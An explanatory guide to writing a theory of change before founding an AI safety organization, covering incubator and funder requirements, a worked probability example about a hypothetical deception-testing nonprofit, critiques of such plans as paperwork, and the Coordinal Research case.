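# Writing a theory of change before founding an AI safety organization

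## What a theory of change is and who asks AI safety founders for one

A theory of change is an explicit account of the causal steps that lead from an organization's activities to its final goal, with the assumptions behind each step. Charities, foundations and government programs use it to plan and evaluate their work, usually as a diagram with some text. In AI safety, the final goal is to reduce the risk of serious harm from artificial intelligence. Some grantmakers want to see the steps before funding anything. Some incubators, which help people start organizations through training, co-founder matching, mentors and access to funders, want to see them too.

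Suppose three researchers want to found a nonprofit that builds tests for deception in AI models. An organization's output is what it produces, here the tests and a report on how current models do on them. An outcome is something other people do differently because of the output, such as an AI company running the tests before a release and holding back a model that fails. Impact is the final effect on the world, here fewer deceptive models in use and less harm from them. Each step from one event to the next is a link, and every link rests on assumptions. The tests have to work on models capable enough to notice that they are being tested, and someone at the company has to want to run them and have the authority to stop a release. Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the organization and what would have happened without it. If the company's own staff were about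 to build equally good tests, the nonprofit could do everything right and still have almost no counterfactual impact.

Practitioners disagree about where outputs end and outcomes begin. Charity Entrepreneurship, a program that trains people to found charities, considers the distinction unimportant as long as founders map the causes and effects. The distinction is probably still worth keeping for a research organization, because it is easy to mistake a published paper for an outcome.

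The idea of a theory of change comes from program evaluation, the branch of social research that studies whether public and charitable programs work. In the 1990s the Aspen Institute, a US policy organization, ran a roundtable on neighborhood programs that tackled housing, health, schooling and jobs together. Evaluators found these programs very hard to assess because they took years, their parts interacted, and there was no obvious comparison group. In a 1995 essay for the roundtable, "Nothing as Practical as Good Theory", the Harvard evaluation researcher Carol Weiss proposed that evaluators have the people who run a program explain why they expect each activity to lead to the next result, and then collect evidence on every step. If the program disappointed, the evaluators could see which step had failed.

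### The argument for requiring one

Weiss wrote mainly about programs that somebody had already decided to run. A funder who asks for a theory of change before launch is asking for a forecast, since there is little or nothing yet to evaluate. Charity Entrepreneurship argued for this practice in a 2023 post drawn mostly from its book for grantmakers.

The post starts by comparing a theory of change to a builder's blueprint. Nobody hires a builder without one, and the stranger the planned house, the more the client wants to know what will hold it up. The post therefore argues that funders should treat a clear theory of change as "table-stakes", the minimum a project needs to be considered. Funders can use it to check whether the causal chain is tight or convoluted, which steps have evidence behind them, which assumptions would be easy to test, and which single point the project's success depends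 on. The charity can use the same chain to decide what to measure later and to structure a first estimate of cost-effectiveness.

Charity Entrepreneurship goes further, claiming that theories of change matter more to charities than business models do to businesses. A firm with a bad idea earns little and soon closes. An ineffective charity may carry on for years, using up money and talented people, because its donors are not the people it is meant to help. The post's example is a research group whose unwritten plan is to review the literature, find useful insights and publish them. Such a group could work hard, collect plenty of citations and change nothing, because the plan has no step in which anyone reads the work, believes it and acts on it.

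The premise about weak feedback applies even more strongly to AI safety. Project Tailwind is a 2026 call for AI safety founders from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* warns applicants that experts in the field disagree on fundamental assumptions and that the outcome they are after, a catastrophe that does not happen, is nearly impossible to measure. The argument for a theory of change also depends on a written chain giving people something to check, and less can be checked in AI safety than in the fields Charity Entrepreneurship knows best. In its model case, a vaccination program in India, staff can see whether a camp opened, whether parents received their incentives and how many children came back for boosters. The nonprofit with the deception tests can count the companies that run them, but not the disasters they prevented. A theory of change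 is therefore more necessary in AI safety but also harder to verify, and funders have to judge its last few links mostly on the strength of the argument.

The contrast with business is also weaker for companies that sell safety products. Coefficient Giving notes in the same answer that a for-profit's revenue won't necessarily track the impact its founders care about. For example, a startup can sell a monitoring tool to many customers even if the tool does little about the worst risks.

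### What incubators ask for

Charity Entrepreneurship, now a program of Ambitious Impact (AIM), does not incubate AI safety organizations, but it is relevant here as a model. Its three rounds in 2026 cover animal welfare, global health, climate work with side benefits for people or animals, and philanthropy itself. It asks less of applicants than its advice to funders might suggest. AIM's researchers choose the charity ideas, and participants pick among them. Charity Entrepreneurship recommended five new charities for its February 2026 cohort alone. The first step of one version of the application form consists of a CV, personality questions and two short free-text questions. Participants learn about theories of change after they join.

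Catalyze Impact, an incubator for AI safety organizations, described its planned pilot as similar to Charity Entrepreneurship's program. But Catalyze wanted some participants to bring their own research directions, so it needed a way to identify the good ones. In the funding proposal for the pilot, it planned to make a first selection and show it to a panel of experts with diverse opinions. It would judge each direction on whether it had a "clear path to impact", whether it could scale, and how promising the panel found it. A "clear path to impact" amounts to a theory of change, and the training was to include a workshop on building one, along with sessions on fundraising, hiring and managing research.

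The proposal also contains Catalyze's own theory of change, which shows how much such a document can leave to the reader. Catalyze starts from a bottleneck: capable researchers want to work on AI safety and cannot find jobs. Its inputs are outreach, vetting, training and introductions to advisers and funders. These should produce founders with skills, a co-founder and a network, then new research organizations, and finally a lower risk of very bad outcomes from advanced AI. The early links come with a good deal of detail. The last one, from more organizations to less risk, gets a few lines on the value of large-scale collaboration and of diverse approaches, although Catalyze does list among its risks that the incubated groups' research may turn out less useful than expected. (Its targets for the pilot belong with the evidence on results.)

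When Catalyze Impact opened applications for its pilot, it asked for little in writing. Applicants needed either a preliminary plan or agenda for a research organization, or a willingness to join someone who had one. That makes sense for a program whose first phase matches co-founders, since an operations person with a finished plan may be harder to match than one without. In 2025 Catalyze Impact was recruiting someone to lead its incubation programs and another person to find and select founders. It had also widened its stated mission to safety and security organizations.

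Other programs even accept people without a project idea. BlueDot's *Incubator Week* brings pairs of potential co-founders to San Francisco for five days. Participants need background knowledge of AI safety and a relevant domain. During the week they develop threat models (accounts of how a particular harm could happen), devise interventions, test their assumptions in calls with experts, and pitch for up to $200,000. BlueDot doesn't require a theory of change on entry, but participants build most of one during the week, starting from the harm and working back to the activity. One advantage of this order is that a team that starts from the harm is less attached to a particular project.

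Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* follows the same sequence over a much longer time. It first selects people for a cohort on the security of AI systems, then pays them for six months to two years while they research a problem and develop a pitch. Admission does not guarantee a grant for the resulting project. The venture firm Fifty Years runs 5050, a program that helps scientists and engineers become founders. Its *Build an Aligned AI Future* offers applicants to the AI track five startup ideas that the firm would like to back, and also invites other ideas. Imperial College London's *5050 Company Creation Programme for Researchers* says applicants to the British version need neither an idea nor a company.

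Seldon Labs, which invests in AI security and assurance startups through a for-profit accelerator, uses theories of change differently, to keep companies working on safety after customers start asking for other things. It planned to take five to ten teams in early 2026 and help them with problem selection, sales strategy and governance. Its funding proposal lists, among the ways the program could fail, that some companies might drift away from safety-critical problems despite "theory-of-change guidance". A company's revenue would not show this drift. *Build the Future of AI Safety*, apparently an early version of Seldon's website, says Seldon will review each application for both potential impact on AI safety and commercial viability.

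The most demanding of these programs, Constellation's Founders Residency, does not use the term "theory of change". Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, will host three to six founding teams from January 2027 and turns away people who are still exploring. It wants "a tested thesis", meaning a plan that the founders have already tested against criticism from people who know the area. Applicants explain what they are building, why it matters and how they tested the idea, and they supply references. A good diagram could answer the first two questions, but to answer the third, founders need to show that they have looked for reasons the plan might fail.

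### What funders ask for

The most detailed wording comes from Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, the laws, policies and company practices that steer AI development. Theory of change is the first of its six criteria and consists of two questions: whether the project has a plausible strategy for making a global catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe, and whether that strategy justifies the activities the applicant wants funded. Applicants can easily overlook the second question, for example by describing a sensible route to safer AI and then requesting money for a conference that has little to do with it.

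The other five criteria are track record, strategic judgment, project risks, cost-effectiveness and scale. Coefficient Giving says that the list is incomplete and that it judges applications as a whole, so listing theory of change first does not necessarily mean it carries the most weight. But applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a short form that the funder reads before inviting a full proposal, and reviewers at that stage looked mainly at the first three criteria. A weak theory of change could therefore end an application before anyone examined the budget.

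Coefficient Giving suggested spending no more than an hour on the form, and expected a full proposal to take two to six hours. Neither figure includes the time needed to work out the plan. It also planned to give no feedback on most expressions of interest, so a founder whose theory of change failed to convince the reader would usually not find out which link the reader had doubted. That is a good reason to show the theory to critics before sending it to a funder.

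For research projects, the same call is more practical about what counts as plausible. A well-scoped proposal will often have a specific audience in mind for the final product. Coefficient Giving also recommends asking whether any of the most plausible findings would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. If no likely finding would change what decision-makers do, the theory of change doesn't extend beyond publishing the paper.

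Coefficient Giving generally discouraged proposals to create new organizations with "broad or multifaceted objectives", though it would consider one built around a single well-defined project. It preferred that founders get good at one thing and expand later. This favors a theory of change with one causal chain that a reader can follow to the end over one with several parallel chains.

In 2025, the same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supplied much of the argument itself. Its *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research listed 21 research areas and explained why they mattered through two scenarios, one involving AI agents near human level and the other involving systems far beyond it. It asked applicants for an expression of interest of just 300 words. They might have to connect their proposals to these scenarios, but they did not have to establish from scratch that misaligned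 AI was worth worrying about. Here too, founders of new research institutes faced more due diligence and a higher bar than people asking for other kinds of grant.

The governance call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving moved staff time from it toward finding and filling critical gaps on its own initiative, and later in the year it launched Project Tailwind. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking describes helping to create missing organizations as part of the job. Its *Build something important* lists initiatives that its grantmakers want to see, each endorsed by one of them, and invites founders to propose something better. A founder who takes up a listed idea presumably doesn't need to persuade the reader that the problem matters and can concentrate on why this approach and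 this team would solve it, while a founder with an unlisted idea has to argue for all of these points.

Coefficient Giving says Tailwind applicants must still "articulate a compelling theory of change". They may have little time to do so. Especially strong candidates can go straight to a short pitch meeting, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for a mathematics institute twelve days after first speaking with its founder. The smallest Tailwind grants, from $200,000 to $2 million, are however partly meant to give founders 9 to 18 months to develop an idea and validate their approach. Applicants for these grants can reasonably present some links in the theory as open questions, provided the money would go toward answering them.

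Of these funders, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund has the least strict requirement. According to its *Our grantmaking process*, its grantmakers are most excited about people with a clear theory of change, meaning a concrete vision of how the work can contribute to a safe transition to advanced AI. They will also fund a project with a vaguer or less direct case if they think it is good enough. Applications don't have to meet any single criterion. One fund manager assesses each application and scores it from −5 to +5, other managers may add their scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average exceeds a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3.

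The fund is lenient in this way because it is willing to pay to find out whether a link holds. Its team was the first to fund Robert Miles's explainer videos on AI safety, partly to learn whether the approach could work, when other funders doubted that this kind of public communication was worth supporting. A rule requiring evidence for every link would have excluded that grant.

The fund is stricter about harm and tries to screen out work with a sufficiently high chance of large downsides. It names two such downsides, speeding up AI progress considerably and "safety-washing", which makes a dangerous system look safer than it is. The three researchers with their deception tests would have to think about both. A developer could use the tests to build a more capable product, or could publish a passing score as proof of safety when the tests had missed the problem. The researchers' theory of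 change would leave out both risks if it traced only the steps from their nonprofit's work to the good result they hope for.

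## How to write one before launch, with a worked example

In its 2023 post *Nailing the basics*, Charity Entrepreneurship doubts that a list of instructions can teach anyone to write a theory of change, and argues that people learn better by trying it and studying real examples. Two of the examples it discusses are worth comparing before the procedure, because AI safety plans tend to have the same gap as the weaker one.

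### Two published examples

The weaker one comes from the Happier Lives Institute, which researches the best ways to make people happier. Its director, Michael Plant, joined Charity Entrepreneurship's program in 2019 with a volunteer group already running. During the program, the team asked whether it should become a mental health think tank or use mass media to promote well-being. According to the institute's *HLI has hatched* (2019), the team ended up "almost back where we started", as a research group, though with a much clearer idea of why. The institute's diagram starts with the research agenda, moves on to results such as money moved, new projects and hires, and ends with happier lives.

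Charity Entrepreneurship considers this better than having no plan beyond publication, because it shows that the research has to reach particular people. But the diagram skips the steps between telling organizations about the research and those organizations acting differently. They would first have to understand it, value it, and use it to change a policy or a way of thinking. Despite this gap, the research had at least one effect that was later measured. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Happier Lives Institute* page put the money the institute had influenced at $8,849,344 by June 2026. That total doesn't show how much of the money would have gone to something equally good anyway.

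The stronger example is the Indian vaccination program in rural Rajasthan. In *Theory of Change*, a lecture for the research center J-PAL, Krishnan (2017) first asked why so few children were fully immunized when vaccines were free. On any given workday 45% of the nurses were absent, and parents could not easily afford a day off work for a benefit they would never see. So the program held monthly camps on fixed dates and gave parents a kilogram of lentils for each immunization and a set of metal plates when a child finished the course. (Charity Entrepreneurship describes these incentives as cash.) The resulting chain is that the camps open and the incentives arrive, parents bring their children, parents return for the later doses, and more children are fully immunized. Krishnan gives something to count at each step and lists assumptions to check, such as that parents trust the camps.

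If the program had failed, staff could have found out how. Krishnan separates implementation failure, such as camps that never open, from theory failure, in which the camps run as planned but parents still stay away. According to J-PAL's *Improving Immunization Rates Through Regular Camps and Incentives in India*, 95% of the planned camps took place. The researchers randomly assigned villages to different versions of the program, so they could test vaccine supply and parents' motivation separately. In villages with camps and lentils, 38.3% of children aged one to three were fully immunized, compared with 16.6% in villages with camps alone and 6.2% in the comparison villages. Adding lentils halved the cost per fully immunized child, from $55.83 to $27.94, because more families used each camp.

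Most AI safety chains look more like the Happier Lives Institute's, since researchers who produce a test, a paper or a policy proposal need a company or a government to act on it. The last link is also weaker than in the Indian case, where studies had already shown that vaccines prevent deaths. An AI safety group usually has no comparable studies to rely on. In *Why Even Experts Don’t Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), Luc Brinkman and colleagues divide impact into adoption and effectiveness. They call a project a "hidden failure" when it has users and funding but does nothing to lower the risk, and the people running it don't notice.

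### Writing the chain

In *Theories of Change*, Ambitious Impact, which runs Charity Entrepreneurship, warns trainee researchers that building a theory of change "shouldn't feel easy" and that anyone who finds it easy has probably overlooked something. It also expects them to go back and forth between the steps as they learn more. The worked example uses the three invented researchers and their deception tests.

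Founders should begin by writing down the harm they want to reduce and by when, such as fewer companies releasing dangerously deceptive models before the end of 2028. The first common mistake Charity Entrepreneurship lists is stopping short of the real goal. A program that aims only to immunize children might choose districts with good clinics, where it can reach the most children, over districts where disease kills more of them. Similarly, researchers whose goal is "companies use our test" may work with the most cooperative company when another has a more dangerous model. Founders can compare their date with how long each step takes, which Ambitious Impact recommends writing down. If building the test takes two years and persuading a company to use it takes another, the test will be too late for a model due next year.

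At this point it's worth checking that the founders have identified the right problem. Ambitious Impact gives the example of a founder who plans a campaign to inform parents about vaccines, when the parents already want them but the clinic is always closed. Similarly, AI companies might have plenty of deception tests but no rule about what to do when a model fails one, in which case another test would change very little.

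The researchers work backward from the harm to the person or body whose decision has to change. In this example, that is whoever can delay a release, perhaps an executive or a safety committee, and the researchers should find out which. PauseAI campaigns for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, and its *Theory of Change* names the decision-makers it hopes to influence. It wants politicians to start treaty negotiations. It also wants to reach Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, companies in the chip supply chain, because it believes that a pause by any one of them would stop the whole industry.

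Charity Entrepreneurship recommends working backward because it reduces confirmation bias. Founders who start from an activity look for evidence that it works, whereas starting from the goal makes them ask which activity the evidence favors. But working backward could lead them to an activity their team would do badly. *Focusing on what matters* (Glade, 2025), a set of workshop slides, recommends reasoning both backward from what the world needs and forward from what the organization is unusually good at. That is probably more realistic for three people who already know how to build tests, provided they would give up the tests if they found no link between them and what the world needs.

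For each link, the founders then state who acts, why that person would do it, what the evidence is, and how likely the link is to hold. Charity Entrepreneurship wants an actor in every step because it is easier to ask why parents might not bring their children to a camp than why children might not arrive. It also wants separate events in separate steps, since a government can introduce a regulation and never enforce it. "Companies adopt the test" has the same fault. A company can run the test and ignore the result, so the researchers need four links:

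1. They build a sound test.
2. A company runs it.
3. The result changes a decision about a release.
4. The changed decision lowers the risk.

It is easy to leave out why someone would act. According to BlueDot Impact's *What makes a good AI safety plan*, a plan should answer "who does what, when, how and why?" and should generally not depend on anyone acting strongly against their own interests. PauseAI's supply-chain route does depend on this, at least until governments apply pressure, and PauseAI also plans to lobby them. But PauseAI doesn't give a probability for any step, so readers can't tell which one it considers most doubtful. The researchers' plan has a milder version of this problem, because delaying a release costs the company money. They need to explain why the company would accept the delay, perhaps to avoid a public incident or to keep a commitment it has already made.

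Next they ask whether an existing organization or AI company would do the work anyway. Glade lists neglecting this question as a common pitfall, and adds in a comment on Charity Entrepreneurship's post that founders usually have several counterfactual worlds to consider. Without the new nonprofit, the company's own staff might build the test, another nonprofit might build a worse one, or nobody might build one. The way to find out is to ask the people most likely to do the work about their plans for the next year.

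Ambitious Impact also tells its trainees to look for unintended consequences at each step. For a safety test, the diagram needs branches for faster AI progress and false reassurance, the two harms that the AI Risk Mitigation Fund screens for. People in the field already argue about the first harm, and *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* includes groups that build evaluations among the startups whose founders have to defend themselves.

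The plan could lead to false reassurance if the first link fails and a company runs an unsound test. One reason to take this risk seriously is a June 2025 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, who used to track AI companies' safety practices, titled "AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims". The researchers could reduce the risk by requiring companies to agree in advance to publish the test's known limits along with any score.

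The written theory of change should still be short. Charity Entrepreneurship prefers a few closely related activities to a long list, since each addition divides the staff's attention and tends to be less cost-effective than the original idea. Ambitious Impact warns against an "arrow jungle", a diagram with so many arrows that nobody can find the main route. Both suggest marking the weak links in color, ideally with explicit probabilities.

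### Testing a link before incorporating

Suppose the researchers give themselves a 0.6 chance of building a sound test. If they succeed, they think there is a 0.4 chance that a company runs it. If a company runs it, there is a 0.25 chance that the result changes a release decision, and if that happens, a 0.5 chance that the change lowers risk. All these numbers are invented. Each one assumes that the earlier links have held, so the researchers can multiply them:

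0.6 × 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.03

With a budget of $600,000 and a 3% chance of producing a risk-reducing decision, the group would spend $20 million per expected decision ($600,000 divided by 0.03). That figure is an average over many such bets, and this group has a 97% chance of producing no such decision. If there is a 50% chance that someone else would have run an equivalent test anyway, the group's own contribution falls to 0.015 and the cost doubles to $40 million. The rest of the example ignores that adjustment to keep the arithmetic simple.

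The researchers look for the most doubtful link that they can easily test. The third link has the lowest probability, but to check it they would need a finished test and a company about to release a model. The second, at 0.4, is nearly as doubtful, and checking it takes some emails and a few weeks of meetings. They can do this before they incorporate, hire anyone or sign a lease. Glade describes a similar approach at the Fish Welfare Initiative, a charity for farmed fish, which tries out the links in its best-guess theory on a small scale and expands only after they have held.

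They should ask for a written agreement to run the test before a release if the test meets a stated standard, because friendly interest is not enough. In Fortune (2024), the founder of Viblio, a video-tagging startup, describes how a team of ten built a working product and found users but still had to close. The founder blames mistaken assumptions, the first being that feedback is enough to prove real demand for a product. Asking for money is a similar check for a safety startup. According to *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, customers who really want a product will try to bargain before they walk away from a high price.

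Before sending the first email, the researchers write down which answers would stop or redirect the project. They might decide not to found the organization if no company developing frontier models signs within eight weeks. They might also decide to take the idea to a regulator if the companies say they would run the test only when a regulator requires it. They count "Come back when you have something to show us" as a no, because founders who have already told their friends about the new organization will otherwise be tempted to hear it as a yes.

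The researchers think a yes and a no are equally likely. A yes would raise the second probability from 0.4 to 0.7, and a no would lower it to 0.1.

| | Chance that a company runs the test | Chance of a risk-reducing decision | Cost per expected decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 0.4 | 0.03 | $20 million |
| After a yes | 0.7 | 0.0525 | about $11.4 million |
| After a no | 0.1 | 0.0075 | $80 million |

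The average of the two possible results is 0.5 × 0.0525 + 0.5 × 0.0075 = 0.03, the same as before, because the researchers' 0.4 already took both possible answers into account and asking does not make the companies more willing on average.

So the test helps only if the researchers would call off the launch after a no. Suppose their funder could spend the same $600,000 on other work that also costs $20 million per expected decision. If the group launches only after a yes, and the funder spends the money elsewhere after a no, the expected number of decisions is 0.5 × 0.0525 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.04125. That is over a third more than 0.03 for the same money. At $20 million per decision, the extra 0.01125 is worth $225,000, far more than a few weeks of meetings would cost.

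Averaging the last column of the table is misleading. The average of $11.4 million and $80 million is about $46 million, which makes it look as if asking the question had made the project worse. One solution, from the discussion of *My cost effectiveness unit*, is to report impact per dollar instead of dollars per unit of impact. The group then gets 0.0875 expected decisions per million dollars after a yes and 0.0125 after a no, which average to 0.05, or the original $20 million per decision.

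### What the guessed numbers can bear

The $20 million estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The cost per decision would fall to about $4 million if all four probabilities were really one and a half times the researchers' guesses, and rise to about $101 million if all four were two-thirds of them. Errors of that size are modest for numbers that nobody has measured. Michael Dickens makes the same point about AI safety estimates in general in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), arguing that readers would disagree widely about the inputs and that changing them would radically change the results.

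Some inputs are wrong. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) attributed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group pointed out that its actual estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The author conceded that other numbers in the post were probably wrong too, and advised readers to enter their own. A founder who borrows a probability should at least check it against the original source.

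The comparison between a yes and a no is more reliable. The project is seven times as likely to succeed after a yes, because 0.7 is seven times 0.1, whatever the other three probabilities are. This assumes that the companies' answer affects only the second link, which may be false. A company that signs readily might have planned to test for deception anyway, or might not intend to act on the result. The researchers can partly check this by having the agreement name the person who will see the score and the score that would delay a release.

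The product also leaves out harmful outcomes. Suppose a changed decision lowers risk half the time, does nothing 30% of the time, and raises risk by as much 20% of the time, for instance because the company drops other safeguards after a passing score. The last factor is then 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3. The product falls to 0.018 and the cost rises to about $33 million per decision, net of the harm. If the researchers believed harm was more likely than benefit, the product would be negative and the project would not be worth funding at any budget.

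Risk-reducing decisions also vary in how much they improve safety. One company might delay a model for a week to fix a minor fault, while another cancels a dangerous release. The researchers can use the figure to choose between two versions of their own project or to decide which link to examine next. A funder would be unwise to use it to rank them against a policy institute whose founders made guesses about different events.

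## How to tell a working theory of change from paperwork

The researchers with the deception tests can now hand a funder one page with four links and a probability on each. They could have produced the same page in an afternoon, after they had already decided to found the nonprofit. Critics suspect this is what usually happens. They complain that people draw the diagram to please a funder once the decision is made, that nobody looks at it again, and that the numbers are made up.

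### Drawn after the decision

International development has plenty of experience with the first problem, because its donors often require theories of change. Stein and Valters (2012), in *Understanding 'Theory of Change' in International Development*, reviewed 48 documents from donors, aid agencies and expert practitioners. They warn that an organization with a program to "sell" may put the donor's preferences ahead of its own judgment and of the people it means to help. It may also list only the assumptions it is comfortable defending. The deception researchers, for example, would be more willing to defend the assumption that they can build a good test than to discuss whether any company wants one. A funder may also turn down an organization that admits how easily its plan could fail.

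That review covers guidance, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Valters (2014), in *Theories of Change in International Development*, studied practice inside The Asia Foundation, a nonprofit with offices across Asia, through field research from four countries and staff interviews. In Sri Lanka, the foundation had supported community mediation for over twenty years. Its theory of change held that mediation improves access to justice, social harmony, and relations between the state and society. Valters found little evidence for the last two. But better relations between state and society were a priority of the British aid department funding the work, and the foundation used them to justify all the programs under that grant. In Timor-Leste, an academic adviser deliberately wrote the theory to be "abstract" and "nebulous". In Nepal, staff and even the mediators came to repeat the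 theory's weakly supported claims when they talked about their work, so a document written for a donor can mislead the people who wrote it.

A theory of change may still be useful even if it was written only because a donor demanded it. A program director in the Philippines told Valters that the office had adopted the method because it was "the flavour of the month" and had then found it useful. The foundation's representative in Cambodia described asking deeper questions about a proposed online campaign against illegal logging. Even in Nepal, some of the broader claims came from field reports of effects that nobody had expected. These accounts come from staff whose employer was a partner in the research, and Valters didn't compare the results of programs with and without a theory of change. They make a reasonable case that the exercise can improve people's thinking, but they don't show whether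 it improves their programs.

Valters also notes that assumptions are harder to change once a program has run for years. Founders who write their theory of change before launch have less to defend, unless they have already promised a particular project to a funder or to each other.

### Filed and never revised

Business plans have the second problem too. In *Judging a business by its cover*, Karlsson and Honig (2009) followed six young firms in a Swedish university incubator for five years. They conducted 37 interviews with founders, employees, bankers and others, and collected over 1,000 pages of documents to compare with what the firms did. Four of the firms wrote a business plan, and none of them updated it.

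Karlsson and Honig use the term "loose coupling" for when a firm adopts a plan to look credible and keeps its daily work separate from it. At a web design firm, a new employee had never read the plan, and the outside investor skimmed it and asked for a one-page summary. The founder of a stock-trading firm was proud of his firm's plan but could not find a copy, despite three reminders over two years. The founders of a third firm said in 2002 that they wanted to keep revising their plan, but by 2004 they had changed nothing.

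The bankers and the investor had little use for the plans. One banker liked a firm's plan but could not base a loan decision on it, because those decisions depended on collateral, income and track record. Most of the pressure to write them came from business schools, incubator managers and government organizations. Honig and Karlsson's earlier *Institutional forces and the written business plan* (2004), which covered 396 new entrepreneurs over two years, also found that outside pressure and imitation helped predict who wrote a plan. Incubators that require a theory of change could easily end up teaching founders to write something that nobody uses. But AI safety funders such as Coefficient Giving do say they judge the theory of change, which gives founders a better reason to write one and a stronger temptation to write what the funder wants to read.

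A study of six small firms with inexperienced founders can't show how common loose coupling is. All six had also started before the study began, so Karlsson and Honig could not test whether planning improves the decisions people make before launch. A plan that nobody reopens may still have been useful if writing it stopped the founders from making a mistake.

After the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center, published a theory of change, one commenter responded that such documents tend to be neglected once written. They show a possible route to impact, the commenter wrote, but don't include who does what by when. The commenter suggested a critical path plan, which schedules the steps and identifies the ones where a delay would hold up everything else.

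Research leaders often believe they have already worked out their strategy organically and that formal planning would add too little to justify the time, according to one participant in a discussion among effective altruism researchers. Many AI safety founders and funders come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Another participant, from a small research organization, largely agreed with the leaders, arguing that people hired for their judgment think about paths to impact every day and that a diagram only gives them a simplified version of what they already know. The first participant had seen programs run into trouble without formal planning. One program's managers decided after some years to measure its impact and found that they had no baseline. Another's realized after some months that they had designed it for people like themselves,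 when part of the audience was quite different.

Charity Entrepreneurship spent years teaching founders to write theories of change before publishing its own in 2023, and a staff member admitted in a comment that its grantmaking program still had none. When it wrote one for its incubator, it noticed that several pieces of its evidence depended on funders always making sound decisions.

The best counterexample is The Asia Foundation's Philippines office. Its program director told Valters that they sometimes had three versions of a theory in one day, and the office regularly asked colleagues and outsiders to criticize its theory. Other offices of the foundation revisited theirs mainly when the British aid department required it. Valters attributes much of the difference to individual staff and each office's habits. The Philippines staff also valued never having to publish their theory. A founder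 could do something similar by keeping a frank version for the team and a few trusted critics, and making sure the funder's version doesn't contradict it.

### What happened at Coordinal Research

Ronak Mehta and Jacques Thibodeau had a real causal argument for their organization, but they hadn't agreed on when to go back and check it. For an application to Catalyze Impact's incubator in late 2024, Mehta built a rough model that scored possible projects on several weighted factors. The model pointed to automating AI safety research, which Mehta hadn't really considered before. Mehta and Thibodeau formed their team during the program.

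Coordinal Research planned to build tools for human safety researchers and systems that could do some of the research on their own. A user would ask for a replication of a published result with some change, and the system would set up the computers, write the code, run the experiments and return a report. The founders bet that AI would speed up research whatever they did, and that it would be good if safety research benefited sooner.

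The founders of Coordinal Research spent much of the first half of 2025 on grant applications and demos. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected them because they had applied as a for-profit. They had decided to become a nonprofit, but told the fund too late for that round. They raised their first $10,000 on the funding platform Manifund. Then an investor who had earlier turned them down came back, and they raised $125,000 in exchange for future shares and incorporated as a for-profit after all.

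Meanwhile, AI companies were building much of the same software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overtook an early version of Coordinal's software and later gained most of the features of another tool Mehta had written. In the summer of 2025, the founders were running workshops on how to use Claude Code. Mehta parted ways with Thibodeau in October and with a second co-founder in late January 2026. By then, Mehta had serious doubts about the original theory of change.

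Mehta made a final effort, partly on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks from the evaluation group METR. In a month, using about $30,000 of computing, the system's average score rose from 0.547 to 1.624, where 1 matches METR's reference solutions. Newer AI models soon equaled or beat that score. The app did worse, and a friend who tried it in February couldn't work out the interface. In April, Coefficient Giving declined to fund a $1 million budget, citing too little research experience. Mehta had already mostly moved on, and let the company go dormant.

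The weak link was the counterfactual one. In May 2026, Mehta concluded that AI companies and the big software frameworks build most such tools by default, and faster than an outside group can. This was hard to see in 2024, before Claude Code existed, but easier by the summer of 2025. The founders could have used a rule written at the start to decide what to do then: "If an AI company's product does this as well as ours, we stop or switch." That is easy to say in hindsight, and no diagram would have fixed the co-founder splits or the months of fundraising.

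### Invented numbers

Mehta had also refused to give funders a back-of-the-envelope calculation of how much the work would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. An estimate in hundredths of a percentage point seemed meaningless to Mehta, who assumed smart funders would accept the argument without one. They didn't, and Mehta later regretted the refusal and blamed it partly on ego.

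A commenter thought it would be a shame to draw that lesson, because made-up numbers are arbitrary and there is no reason to think they are precise enough to guide action in the way people often let them. Mehta replied that the regret was largely about fundraising, since one potential funder had declined specifically because there was no estimate. Funders need some way to compare projects, and making an estimate can improve the founder's own calibration (how well stated probabilities match what happens) even when the result is too imprecise to act on.

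Mehta's point about fundraising more or less supports the critics' case, because a number written to get past a funder is paperwork. The point about calibration is better, but it applies only to estimates that can be checked. Nobody will ever find out whether Coordinal would have reduced existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, so a founder can't learn much from guessing that number. A founder can learn more from estimating the chance that an AI company releases an equivalent tool within a year, because they can check the result. If Mehta and Thibodeau had put that chance at 20% in early 2025 and such a tool had then appeared, they would have learned something about their judgment as well as their market.

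Founders should therefore focus on estimating the early links, such as the chance that a company agrees to run the deception test within eight weeks. A wide range or a verbal argument is enough for the last link. The commenter's objection still applies to the researchers' final figure, the cost per decision.

### When software draws the diagram

Free tools can now draft a theory of change diagram for founders. The *Founder Toolkit*, a list of resources for people starting AI safety organizations, includes a Theory of Change Builder that works from whatever documents the user provides. Aguiar, who made another generator, advertises that it does in seconds what took others weeks or months.

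Manifund built an experimental tool in which language models search the web and score a grant proposal on criteria the funder chooses, which might include the strength of its theory of change. Another model then combines the scores into an overall evaluation. One model could therefore write a theory of change and another could grade it before a person checks whether it is true.

A polished diagram used to show that someone had spent hours on it, but it shows very little now that a language model can produce one. A muddled diagram probably counts against the founders more than it used to, since a model could have tidied it for them. Readers can learn more from facts that a model could not have supplied until someone found them out, such as who at the company can delay a release, what that person said when the researchers called, and which link in the theory they changed afterwards. It doesn't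 matter much if a model typed those facts into the diagram.

Writing a theory of change may also be useful in itself. Staff at the Happier Lives Institute found it painful to write theirs because they had to spell out their assumptions and uncertainties and then discuss them. One of them thought that otherwise people on the team would have had different plans in mind. A founder who uploads some documents to a language model and accepts its draft skips that discussion. Founders should probably write the first version themselves, then ask a model for the most likely ways each link could fail.

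### Checks for founders and reviewers

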